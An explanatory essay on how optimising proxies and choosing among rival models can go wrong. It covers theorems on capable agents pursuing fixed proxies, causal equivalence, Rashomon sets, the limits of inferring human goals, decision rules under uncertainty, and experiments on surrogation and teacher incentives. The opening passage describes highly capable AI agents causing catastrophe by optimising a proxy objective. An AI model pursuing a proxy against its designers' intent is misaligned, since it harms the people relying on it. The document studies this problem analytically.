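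Under their conditions, a highly capable agent avoids catastrophe only if the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information, measured in bits, about what the designer wants. Random or simple behaviour is safe, so the danger comes from the agent's competence. They also prove that constraining the agent's capability by the right amount averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, but the proof does not give developers a way to find that amount. The result agrees with the simpler models, where outcomes improve and then worsen as pressure increases, so moderate pressure does best.

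The theorem also covers only proxies that stay fixed and contain no information about the environment beyond what the designer's wishes already imply. It doesn't apply when designers watch what the agent does and revise the objective, or when they score the agent's actions directly, for example by training it to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues note that imitation gives up the main attraction of rewarding outcomes, which is that an agent might achieve something no human knows how to do, such as curing cancer.

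## Arguments about rival interpretations of the same system

The mathematical results on proxies assume that someone knows how the options, the proxy and the goal are related. People who run institutions more often have several accounts of those relations that all fit their records, and some of these accounts imply opposite actions. More data of the same kind may not help them choose between the accounts.

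### One correlation, two causal models

Suppose a school finds that pupils who had extra tutoring scored 50 on average in the final exam, while the rest scored 60. One interpretation is that the school assigned tutoring without regard to ability, and the sessions lowered pupils' scores by 10 marks because they displaced more useful study. If so, the school should stop them. Another is that teachers sent their weakest pupils, who would have scored 45 on average without help. In that case, tutoring adds 5 marks, and the school should offer more of it.

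Both accounts fit the two averages of 50 and 60 exactly, so even a million more records of the same kind would not show which is right. The school could test them by drawing lots for tutoring among the pupils whom teachers had picked. Those who got a place would average 10 marks below the others if tutoring does harm, and 5 marks above them if it helps.

Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, call two models *observationally equivalent* if they imply the same distribution of observed data, and *interventionally equivalent* if they also agree about the effects of interventions. Two variables are enough to show the difference. Let N₁ and N₂ be independent noise terms, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and compare two models adapted from an example of theirs:

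- Y causes X: Y = N₂ and X = Y + N₁.
- X causes Y: X = √2 × N₁ and Y = X/2 + N₂/√2.

In both models X has variance 2, Y has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. Since all the variables are normally distributed, no number of observations is enough to tell the models apart. But setting X to 10 leaves the average of Y at 0 if Y causes X, and raises it to 5 if X causes Y.

Background knowledge sometimes settles which interpretation is right without an experiment. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) gives the example of a garden sprinkler whose setting varies with the season. A model in which the sprinkler controls the season can fit the same records, but we know that sprinklers don't affect the seasons. Economists seldom have such firm knowledge. Goodhart and Crockett took money moving before incomes as evidence of causation, but firms that expect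 to spend more may borrow first, which would produce the same sequence.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on learning from observation alone. Suppose two models fit everything observed but disagree about 40 per cent of the possible interventions. Any prediction about a disputed intervention is wrong under at least one of the models, so a learner who cannot rule out either will have an error rate of at least 20 per cent under one of them. More data of the same kind do not lower this minimum if they never include situations that would distinguish the models.

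They also tested neural networks on images of three handwritten digits in which the hue of the ink varied with the size of the digit. After training on 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but this test did not show how they would respond to edited images. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with shape-based labels in 26 per cent of cases, and hue-based labels disagreed with shape-based labels equally often.

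Khanzadeh and colleagues' remedy is to choose an intervention about which the remaining models disagree, observe the result, discard the models it contradicts and repeat. The procedure stops when the remaining models agree about every intervention below a set cost. In the main experiment this took 13.6 edits per image on average. If the true model was among the original candidates, the remaining models also agree with it about those interventions. Several models may remain, but a decision-maker considering only those interventions does not need to choose between them.

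### Models that fit almost equally well

The two accounts of tutoring fit the data equally well. Statisticians more often face a large number of models that fit almost equally well, which they call a Rashomon set. Take a class of models F, let L(f) be the average error, or loss, of a model f, and let f* be the model in the class with the lowest loss. For a small tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}.

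If the best model misclassifies 10 per cent of cases and the tolerance ε is 1 percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that misclassifies up to 11 per cent. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, credits the term to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici. Their *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures loss against a reference model that need not be the best one. The set therefore depends on the analyst's choice of class, tolerance and measure of loss.

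In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Breiman (2001) used the name "Rashomon Effect" for cases in which many different models predict the same data about equally well. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. There are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 predictors from 30 variables, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. Breiman gives three such equations as an illustration. One has no variable in common with the other two, which share a single variable, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

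Models that predict almost equally well can still behave very differently. D'Amour and 39 colleagues trained several versions of the same systems, including image classifiers and models of clinical risk, usually changing only the random starting weights. The versions scored almost identically on ordinary test data. On "stress tests", such as pixelated images or pictures from a different type of camera, their scores varied much more, sometimes ten times as much.

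Breiman suggested addressing the problem by averaging many models, which makes predictions more stable and often more accurate. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) reports that ensembles built from a Rashomon set can outperform individual decision-making policies when conditions change. D'Amour accepts that averaging helps with prediction, but points out that an average of contradictory causal models is rarely the right answer to a causal question. For example, averaging the two accounts of tutoring gives a loss of 2.5 marks. That estimate of tutoring's effect is wrong if either account is right, although a school that had to decide tomorrow might still act on it.

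Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that having many good models is useful because some of them are likely to be simple. The argument applies to noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. If a region of complex functions performs about equally well, it probably contains a smoother, simpler function that performs as well. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires in New York from records going back to the 1880s, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and engineers who could read the simpler model helped the team correct the data. A simple model is easier to criticise, but its simplicity is not evidence that its causes are right. Rudin recommends studying causes with methods that do not depend on any single model.

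### Inferring goals from behaviour

An observer may want to know what a person is trying to achieve. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. This function assigns a value to each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone is not enough to determine the reward function.

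They describe a person by two unknowns. The reward function R states what the person wants. The planner p is the person's decision procedure, including every bias and limitation, and it turns a reward function into a policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in each situation. An observer who knows π can accept any pair for which

p(R) = π.

A man who smokes every evening may enjoy smoking and be acting sensibly, or he may want to stop but lack the willpower. Both explanations predict the same behavior, but an assistant who wanted to help him would buy him cigarettes in the first case and hide them in the second.

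Every reward function is compatible with the person's behavior, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs the person's policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the consequence is serious for an observer who acts on a guess about the reward function. Applying an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the observer does, there is some reward function under which the person ends up at least half as far from the best outcome as the worst possible guess could leave them.

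An experiment could decide between the accounts of the tutoring because they predicted different marks under a lottery. Observing the smoker further does not help in the same way, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the smoker would do in every situation. If the smoker says he wants to give up, that is also behaviour, and the observer can infer what he wants from it only by assuming that he means it.

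Scientists usually escape such results by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any can be:

- The person has no preferences and carries out π regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what π prescribes and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
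- The person dislikes doing exactly what π prescribes and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Applying a compatible planner to its reward function produces the policy π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. The absurd explanations are close to this minimum because each needs only π and a few extra instructions. An explanation that most people would accept also has a counterpart of almost the same length, which reverses the sign of every reward and uses a planner that reverses it back before deciding. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

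These results require a "reasonable" programming language, because a contrived one could give any explanation a very short code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. The practical warning still applies even if the conjecture is false, because simplicity would still leave a near-tie between an explanation and its mirror image.

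People infer one another's goals and often agree about what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others probably want and what counts as acting sensibly, and that people did not learn these from observation alone. A program would need similar assumptions to infer people's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a reason to look for a minimal set of assumptions rather than give up.

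### Whether there is a single goal to miss

Charlie Steiner questions whether there is one set of human values to infer. Goodhart's law, as usually stated, compares a proxy with a single true goal, and so do the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. Steiner calls this picture Absolute Goodhart in *Goodhart: Endgame*. An AI system's task looks hopeless if it has to hit one exact target and a slight miss leads to disaster under strong optimisation.

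Steiner objects that a person is a physical system, and anyone who attributes preferences to that system has to choose a model of it. Even complete knowledge of a brain may leave several acceptable models. He therefore proposes Relative Goodhart, in which one can compare a set of inferred values only with other sets of inferred values. An observer might infer the smoker's values from what he does, from what he says, or from what he would say after a month without cigarettes. The three sets would match on most of his life, including his desire for food and his dislike of pain. But a machine that optimised hard for one of them could bring about conditions in which they differ sharply. The mathematics of diverging tails then describes how the interpretations diverge.

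On this view, a system could go wrong by modeling people in a way they would object to, or by settling conflicts between models in a way people would object to. It could also push the world into a state where no interpretation of people as having preferences fits any more. Steiner wants such systems to learn how people wish to be interpreted, which he calls their meta-preferences. He acknowledges that this is circular, because learning those wishes also requires an interpretation, but he considers the circularity acceptable.

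Steiner grants that in most familiar examples of Goodhart's law, people simply mispredict what optimising the proxy will do, and that assuming true values works well in those cases. For example, it is clear without a theory of value that British ministers did not want the recession of 1980.

Readers of Steiner's essays have replied that doing without true values leaves the problem in place or makes it worse. If a proxy fails even when there is a well-defined goal, it fails in the most favourable case. Without such a goal, the same divergence can occur, and designers have no standard for measuring it. A comment on *Goodhart: Endgame* objects that avoiding unfamiliar states may be impossible in practice, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies.

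The reply seems right about the difficulty. Relative Goodhart describes the problem better than it solves it, and Steiner presents it that way, listing unsolved questions such as how an AI system would find models of people as agents within a larger model of the world. It does suggest checking whether all the reasonable interpretations of what people want favour the same option. If so, their differences do not matter to the choice. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how to act while the interpretations conflict.

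### Stirling's case against the definitive interpretation

In *Keep it complex*, Stirling (2010) argues that experts should resist pressure to present policymakers with a single "definitive" interpretation. His main example is a set of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many of the studies give very narrow uncertainty ranges or none, but across the set the results differ by many orders of magnitude and can support almost any ranking of the technologies.

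The results of the 63 studies vary so widely that a minister who received only one study would have a badly mistaken idea of how much experts knew. Some of the studies may omit important harms or use poor data, and a careful reviewer would give those less weight.

Stirling distinguishes four states of knowledge, depending on what advisers know about possible outcomes and about their probabilities:

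| State | What advisers know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The outcomes and their probabilities | Road safety statistics |
| Uncertainty | The outcomes, but no firm basis for probabilities | Setting interest rates |
| Ambiguity | They disagree about which options, outcomes or harms matter | Genetically modified crops |
| Ignorance | Neither the full range of outcomes nor their probabilities | Damage to the ozone layer from chemicals that seemed harmless |

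The same problem can move from one state to another. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness* applies the scheme to epidemics, which planners may treat as a manageable risk at one moment and know almost nothing about at another. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* lists several choices that even a calculation of risk requires but cannot settle, including which technologies to compare and how to weigh different harms.

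Stirling wants advice to be *plural*, presenting several reasonable interpretations, and *conditional*, stating the assumptions and values each depends on. He cites the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which publishes its members' differing recommendations with their reasons and still sets an interest rate. When he and colleagues mapped the views of scientific advisers on genetically modified crops, civil servants told him the results would be useless for policy, but the minister concerned, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. These are a participant's recollections, and they show that plural advice is workable but not that it leads to better decisions.

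Many statisticians reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* reports the Bayesian view that subjective probabilities are the only coherent way to compare options with uncertain outcomes. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises the philosopher Dominic Roser's argument that weakly supported probabilities should still guide policy if no better ones exist, which would mean the distinction makes no practical difference.

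Roser's reply works best against Stirling's category of uncertainty, because anyone who must act will treat some outcomes as more likely than others and may as well say so. The reply has less force against ambiguity, because a probability does not settle whether a loss of farmland birds should count against a rise in crop yields. It also has less force when nobody has thought of a particular harm, because nobody can then assign that harm a useful probability.

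### Choosing when two models disagree

A government has two models of its economy, A and B, and thinks A is 55 per cent likely to be correct. It has three policies to choose from, and the table gives their payoffs in arbitrary units. The table shows how much the choice depends on that probability and on the rule for using it.

| Policy | Payoff if A is true | Payoff if B is true | Average at 55% for A | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
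|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −12 | 0.10 | −12 | 21 |
| 2 | −8 | +9 | −0.35 | −8 | 18 |
| 3 | +4 | +3 | 3.55 | +3 | 6 |

A government that picks the likelier model and then the best policy under it is relying on one interpretation. It will choose policy 1, which has an average payoff close to zero and a 45 per cent chance of losing 12. Policy 3 is not the best choice under either model, but its average payoff is 3.55.

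*Averaging* weights each payoff by the probability of its model. If p is the probability of A, policy 1 has an expected payoff of 22p − 12 and policy 3 has one of 3 + p. Policy 1 is better only if p is above 15/21, or about 71 per cent. By a similar calculation, policy 2 is best only if p is below 33 per cent. The government therefore does not need an exact probability, because policy 3 is best whenever p is between 33 and 71 per cent.

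*Maximin* ignores probabilities and picks the policy whose worst payoff is highest, which is again policy 3. *Minimax regret*, one of the rules Stirling mentions, picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's payoff and that of the best policy for the true model. Policy 1's regret is 0 if A is true and 9 − (−12) = 21 if B is true. Policy 3's regret is 6 in either case, so its maximum regret is the lowest of the three.

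The rules agree here because the table contains a policy that does tolerably well under both models. If policy 3 were unavailable, averaging would favour policy 1 by a small margin, while maximin and minimax regret would favour policy 2. If evidence raised the probability of A to 80 per cent, averaging would switch to policy 1, which would average 5.6 against 3.8 for policy 3, but the other two rules would still select policy 3 because they ignore probabilities. If a fourth policy yielded 3.5 under both models, maximin would select it for its better worst case, while minimax regret and averaging with A at 55 per cent would narrowly favour policy 3.

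Minimax regret has an odder weakness, which is that adding an option the rule rejects can change which of the other options it selects. Suppose the original table also included a reckless policy with payoffs of +30 under A and −40 under B. Its maximum regret is 49, so the rule rejects it. However, it raises the best possible payoff under A from 10 to 30, which increases the regret of every other policy under A. The largest regret of policy 3 becomes 26, while that of policy 1 remains 21, so the rule now selects policy 1.

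The government could also try to find out which model is true. It would then earn 10 or 9, depending on the model, for an average of 9.55 at the current odds. That is 6 units more than choosing policy 3 now, so a trial that settled the question would be worth running if it cost less than 6 units. The trial would have to distinguish between the models, as the lottery for tutoring did. Another survey of the same kind might not change the odds.

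### From two models to many scenarios

Robust decision making extends this reasoning to thousands of scenarios. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it for problems such as long-term water planning, where nobody can confidently predict rainfall, demand and prices. Analysts use computers to test each candidate policy under many combinations of assumptions. They then look for conditions shared by the scenarios in which a policy fails, and revise the policy to protect against them.

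Suppose the economy in the table could lie anywhere between B and A, with payoffs changing in proportion to its position. Across evenly spaced scenarios, policy 1 makes a loss in 55 per cent, policy 2 in 47 per cent and policy 3 in none. Policy 1 makes a loss wherever the economy is less than about 55 per cent of the way from B to A, so the analysts could then ask whether some early sign would show that the economy was in that range.

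The percentages are shares of scenarios, not probabilities. An analyst who added many more scenarios close to A would make policy 1 look better without learning anything about the economy. The method also depends on how different the scenarios are. A thousand runs of one model, even with different settings, all share any mistake in the model.

### Agreement between models

The biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that scientists should study a complex system using several models that simplify it in different ways. He thought no single model of a biological population could be general, realistic and precise at once. If the models agree on a result, it probably does not depend on any one simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. The philosopher William Wimsatt later extended the idea to instruments and experiments. He argued that people have more reason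 to believe in something they can detect in several independent ways, but warned that methods that seem independent may not be.

In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models proves a result only if at least one of the models is known to be true. Otherwise, the models may agree because they share a false assumption. Orzack and Sober also doubted that anyone had clearly explained what makes two models independent. Levins replied that comparing models helps separate conclusions that come from their common biological core from those that come from their simplifications. His reply answers part of the objection, but the core still needs support from observation.

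Agreement between models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three are right is 0.343 and that all three are wrong is 0.027, so an answer they agree on is 93 per cent likely to be correct. If they instead share an assumption that is false 20 per cent of the time, and all answer wrongly when it is false, an answer they agree on is only 73 per cent likely to be correct, even though each model is still right 70 per cent of the time. With ten such models, the figure falls to 51 per cent. Ten models with separate faults would seldom all be right, so unanimous agreement makes a shared fault more likely.

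Khanzadeh and colleagues met this problem in their experiments. Their procedure guarantees that the surviving models are right about the permitted interventions only if the candidates included the true model. Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. The survivors could then agree with one another and be wrong about interventions on that unit, with no sign of the error. Twenty more interventions, chosen at random, refuted 69 per cent of the certificates. These random checks found much of what a search guided by the models' disagreements had missed because the models agreed there.

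Agreement can also result from the process used to reach it. Stirling describes expert committees that spend hours negotiating a common interpretation. When a committee's task is to agree, its agreement is weaker evidence about the world.

### The charge that pluralism licenses any view

When many interpretations fit the evidence, people may be able to choose whichever suits them. The 63 energy studies, for example, could together justify almost any ranking. People can exploit this freedom most easily when they present one study as definitive and leave out the other 62. If an adviser shows the whole range and states the assumptions behind each result, a reader can see which assumptions a given ranking depends on. Separate teams of analysts often reach different conclusions from the same data, so this range exists whether or not an adviser reports it.

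People who consider several models can still reject many models and policies. A Rashomon set leaves out every model that predicts clearly worse than the best one. In the decision table, a policy with payoffs of +2 under A and +1 under B would do worse than policy 3 whichever model is true, so no probability assigned to A could justify choosing it. Someone who argues for policy 1 because of its average payoff must believe that A is more than 71 per cent likely, and others can ask for evidence of that. A lottery would settle the disagreement over tutoring.

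Disagreements about values are harder to narrow, because no experiment shows how to weigh birds against crops. Conditional advice, which recommends a policy for each set of values, can at least prevent people from presenting such a disagreement as a dispute about facts. It can also reveal that two groups with different values favour the same policy.

The charge has more force against organisations that invent doubt on purpose. A company that wants to delay a regulation can pay for a model in which its product is harmless, then demand that officials treat it as one of several reasonable interpretations. Maximin and minimax regret are especially vulnerable to this tactic, because adding a single model or option, however implausible, can change what they recommend. Averaging is less vulnerable, since an implausible model can be given a small weight, but somebody must choose the weight. Stirling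 concedes that plural advice is still subject to political pressure, and claims only that it makes the pressure easier to see. A public body that compares models can protect itself further by setting the criteria for admitting them, such as a record of correct predictions, before it knows which policy each model favours.

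## Experiments with people

In the decision table, the government knows its two models and the payoff of every policy. People who run a town or a firm have to work out how it behaves while it keeps changing and their earlier decisions take effect. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people cope with this by putting them in charge of simulated systems. Accounting researchers and economists have studied measures more directly, by comparing people who are given a measure, or pay that depends on one, with people who have neither.

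### Simulated towns and regions

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner built several such systems. In the Tanaland study, which he published with Franz Reither in 1978, twelve people tried to improve the lives of farmers and herders in an imaginary part of East Africa. They had dictatorial powers over matters such as wells, fertiliser, hunting and medical care, and could step in at six points during ten simulated years. Most caused a famine. Better food and medicine lowered the death rate, the population grew, and after some years the harvest could no longer feed it.

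In the Lohhausen study, 48 people each governed a small simulated town for ten simulated years over eight sessions. The psychologist Funke likens the role to an omnipotent mayor's. Participants could set taxes, build houses and direct the watch factory that employed much of the town. Their only instruction was to look after the town's well-being, so Dörner's team judged success by several indicators, including unemployment, the town's finances and the residents' satisfaction.

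Successful mayors made more decisions, asked more often why something had happened, and tested their ideas before relying on them. Unsuccessful ones jumped from problem to problem, or withdrew into a minor one they could manage. Intelligence test scores hardly predicted who would succeed. The researchers varied the training between groups, but this made little difference.

Dörner also reported that participants often traced everything in a system to one central variable, which he called a reductive hypothesis. This finding is the closest to reliance on a single interpretation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the counts of decisions and questions. The researchers inferred it from what participants said and did, and never assigned anyone to think in terms of one variable. Simple explanations could also be a result of doing badly rather than a cause, since Dörner himself thought that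 people who feel they are losing control retreat into such explanations and into small tasks. More recently, Dörner and Güss observed people managing a chocolate company, a tribe of semi-nomads in the Sahel and a fire service, and sorted their mistakes into 24 kinds. Managers can use the list to watch for these mistakes, but it doesn't measure how much harm each one does.

Researchers had often blamed poor results on people's mental models (their ideas of what causes what) without measuring those models. In *Mental Models, Decision Making and Performance in Complex Tasks*, Gary and Wood measured them using a simulation in which participants managed a product over its life cycle. Participants with more accurate models performed better. However, the models were not randomly assigned, so ability or effort may explain some of the difference.

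Concentrating on one thing at a time can also help. In *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023), 302 people managed a simulated farm for 20 rounds and earned a bonus for ending close to a set of target values. Some first received an intermediate goal, which the researchers had computed from a model of the task and of how people pursue goals. The goal disappeared once they reached it, and having it improved their performance. A temporary target can therefore be useful if whoever sets it understands the system and withdraws the target once it is reached.

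### The beer distribution game

John Sterman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied a narrower mistake, which he could estimate from players' decisions. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed the beer distribution game, a board game that MIT had used in teaching for nearly three decades. The journal version appeared in 1989.

Four players form a supply chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player fills orders from the next player down the chain and decides how much beer to order from the next one up or, at the factory, how much to brew. Beer usually takes about four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case on back order costs a dollar. The team with the lowest total cost wins the money that all the players have staked. Customers buy four cases a week at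 first, then eight from the fifth week on. Only the retailer sees this demand, and the players may not confer.

Sterman collected records from 192 players in 48 games. After discarding games with substantial bookkeeping errors, he analysed 11 teams, or 44 players. Their costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same limited information. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the players, because Sterman chose the rule's settings by testing them on a pattern of demand that the players did not know in advance. But he found that the discarded games tended to have slightly higher costs, so the players he kept were, if anything, better than average.

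Orders and stocks swung widely in all 11 teams. Weekly customer demand rose by 4 cases, yet factory orders climbed from 4 cases to an average peak of 32. Players first ran out of beer, and backlogs reached 35 cases on average. Then the beer they had ordered arrived all at once, and stocks rose to an average peak of 40 cases.

Sterman explained the orders with a rule of this form:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order).

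Here α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. Suppose a player is 12 cases short, corrects two-thirds of the remaining shortfall each week, and waits three weeks for the first delivery. If β is 1, the player orders a little under 12 extra cases in those three weeks. If β is 0, the player orders 8 extra cases each week, for a total of 24, which is twice what was needed.

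The rule accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in a typical player's orders. On average β was only 0.34, which in the example leads to about 19 extra cases, and only five of the 44 players took account of more than two-thirds of the beer on order. The player at one factory ignored it completely, and orders there reached 50 cases a week and unsold stock later reached 69 cases. The player at another factory counted all of it, and that factory's orders varied less than the orders it received. Failing to count beer on order therefore accounted for much of the difference between good and poor performance, although the estimate of β depends on whether Sterman chose the right kind of rule.

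After the game, Sterman asked players to draw what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew orders that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed, and many said that better forecasts of demand would have helped them. Few thought their own decisions had caused the swings. Sterman regards this mistake as a serious obstacle to learning, because it leads people to work on their forecasts instead of their ordering.

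The belief was wrong but understandable. A player at the factory received orders that rose and then collapsed, and could not tell from those orders alone whether customers or the other players were responsible. The sketches came after play had ended, so they cannot show that the belief caused the ordering.

In a later experiment, reported in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player the distribution of customer demand. Orders still varied more the further the player was from the customer, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect, and players still gave too little weight to beer on order. In a second experiment, players could also see one another's inventories, which reduced the swings in orders but did not remove them. Neglecting beer on order is therefore enough to cause the swings, even without a mistaken theory about customers.

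Players were scored on the same costs they were trying to keep down. Like the British tax switch of 1979, the game therefore shows that a wrong interpretation can do harm even when the measure is sound.

### Surrogation

People can also understand a measure well but lose sight of its purpose. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) call it *surrogation* when managers act as though a measure were the goal it stands for. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers may track the score on a satisfaction survey. A manager who surrogates will treat a higher score as greater satisfaction, even if the survey misses most of the unhappy customers.

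Choi and colleagues expected surrogation because people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Customer satisfaction is hard to judge, while a survey score is easy to read. In two experiments, they varied whether managers' pay depended on one measure of a strategic goal or several. Surrogation was more common with one measure. This supports using several, since it is harder to mistake the survey score for satisfaction when complaints and repeat purchases also count. But all three measures could still miss the same thing, such as the opinions of people who looked at the product and decided not to buy it.

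A manager who chases a bonus may know that the measure is flawed, so an experiment has to distinguish surrogation from self-interest. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, shows how difficult this is. Eighty online workers imagined running a city's water treatment plant, and each chose one of nine cheaper treatments. All nine met the legal standard, but larger savings came with more microorganisms in the water. Half the workers earned a fixed sum, and the other half earned a fifth of what their choice saved the plant.

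On a scale of 1 to 9, where higher numbers meant larger savings, participants chose an average of 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a large difference of about one standard deviation. Describing the city council as rigid or flexible had no detectable effect. Akinyele interprets the higher choices as surrogation, on the theory that people who concentrate on one thing fail to notice others. But participants offered the bonus were choosing their own pay, so someone who fully understood the risk to the water, and knew that nobody would drink it, would have made the same choice.

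Experiments without a bonus avoid this problem. *Surrogation* found that the presence of a measure led managers to surrogate even when their pay did not depend on it. It also found evidence that keeping a measure and its goal apart takes mental effort. In a brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, brain regions that respond more strongly to concrete words than to abstract ones were also more active when participants processed phrases about measures than phrases about strategy. This fits the mental-effort account and suggests why measures are easier to think about, but brain activity alone cannot show that someone has confused a measure with the strategy.

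Organisations may be able to reduce surrogation by changing how managers work with a measure. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found less surrogation among managers who had helped to choose the strategy. Discussing the strategy without helping to choose it did not reliably have this effect. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) tested more flexible measurement systems and found that they reduced surrogation only when the business environment was changing quickly and choosing one investment meant giving up another.

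### Value capture

Nguyen's broader claim is that a simple metric can replace a person's richer values, a process called value capture. For example, someone takes up walking for health and pleasure, buys a step counter, and ends up pacing the living room at night to reach 10,000 steps. Applicants to law school once had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, but with a published ranking they can aim for the highest-ranked school that will admit them.

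Nguyen thinks people find such measures attractive because they are clear and make it easy for people to compare themselves with others. His main objection is that institutions design them for their own purposes. A figure that has to mean the same thing in every office must leave out most of what is particular to one person's life. On this view, people who adopt the figure as their own value lose something even if it is accurate, because they have given up working out what matters to them.

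The experiments on surrogation test one step in this account, showing that people sometimes reason about a measure as if it were the thing it represents. This happened even without bonuses, so simple greed is an unlikely explanation. But the participants pursued an imaginary company's strategy only briefly and had no long-held values about it to lose. The experimenters also did not test whether the measure still affected participants' choices months later. Nguyen's claim is about lasting changes in what people want for themselves. A closer test would be to record what people care about before they receive a measure, take the measure away after a year, and see whether their old concerns return.

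His claim that such a change leaves people worse off is partly philosophical. Someone who values steps for their own sake may be content, and no experiment can settle whether they are worse off despite being content.

### Randomised trials of incentives

Economists have tested what happens when teachers and factory workers earn more for raising a measure. Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that workers will neglect whatever the bonus leaves out, unless the rewarded work also helps with it. Three well-known trials produced different results. The table gives the effects in the two school trials in standard deviations of pupils' scores. A gain of 0.27 standard deviations would move an average pupil to about the 61st percentile.

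| Trial | Sample | Rewarded measure | Unrewarded measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, second year | 100 schools | Official exams: +0.14 | Other exams: no clear gain |
| India, after two years | 300 schools | Maths: +0.27; language: +0.17 | Science: +0.11; social studies: +0.18 |
| China, workers on a flat wage | 126 workers across both groups | Large rise in quantity | Sharp fall in quality |
| China, workers already on piece rates | As above | Small rise in quantity | No change in quality |

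In Kenya, Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer studied prizes for teachers worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a month's salary. Teachers in half of the 100 schools could win them, based on the whole school's results in the official district exams. Pupils who missed an exam counted as having done badly, and more pupils in the eligible schools turned up for the exams. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The gains in exam scores did not last after the prizes ended, as one would expect if teachers had coached pupils for a particular exam.

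Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman ran the Indian trial in rural government schools in Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools each teacher could earn a bonus for improvements in their pupils' average scores, in another 100 the bonus depended on the whole school's average, and 100 schools had no bonus. Again, teachers were absent as often as before, but they reported giving more extra classes, homework and practice tests when they came. In a later paper, Muralidharan found that pupils who had spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses were 0.54 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.35 ahead in language. Whole-school bonuses had much smaller effects.

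The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the researchers tested for different side effects. The Kenyan team gave pupils a different exam, which would reveal coaching for the official one, while the Indian team tested unrewarded subjects such as science to see whether they had lost teaching time. Pupils who read better can also understand more of a science test, so their science scores can rise even if teachers neglect the subject somewhat.

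The Indian tests included a closer counterpart to the Kenyan check. Some questions resembled textbook exercises, while others required pupils to apply an idea in an unfamiliar form, and scores rose on both kinds. The trials disagree on this point, probably mainly because of how the tests were designed. If teachers can't predict the questions, the easiest way to raise scores may be to teach the subject. Independent staff also ran the Indian tests, which left little room for the manipulation that occurred in some Chicago schools. The form of payment may also have contributed. An Indian teacher was paid for each point of improvement above a minimum, while a Kenyan school had to outperform others to win. But no one varied these features within a single trial, so this explanation rests on a comparison between two countries.

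Fuhai Hong, Tanjim Hossain, John List and Michihito Tanaka measured quantity and quality separately in Chinese factories, using more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers. Their experimental bonus rewarded only quantity. Workers on a flat wage produced far more and made more mistakes, while those already on piece rates changed little, probably because piece rates had already given them a motive to hurry. Speed competes with care in this kind of work, whereas maths and reading support other subjects. Together, the three trials support the multitask model better than any one of them does alone, because the model predicts neglect only when the tasks compete.

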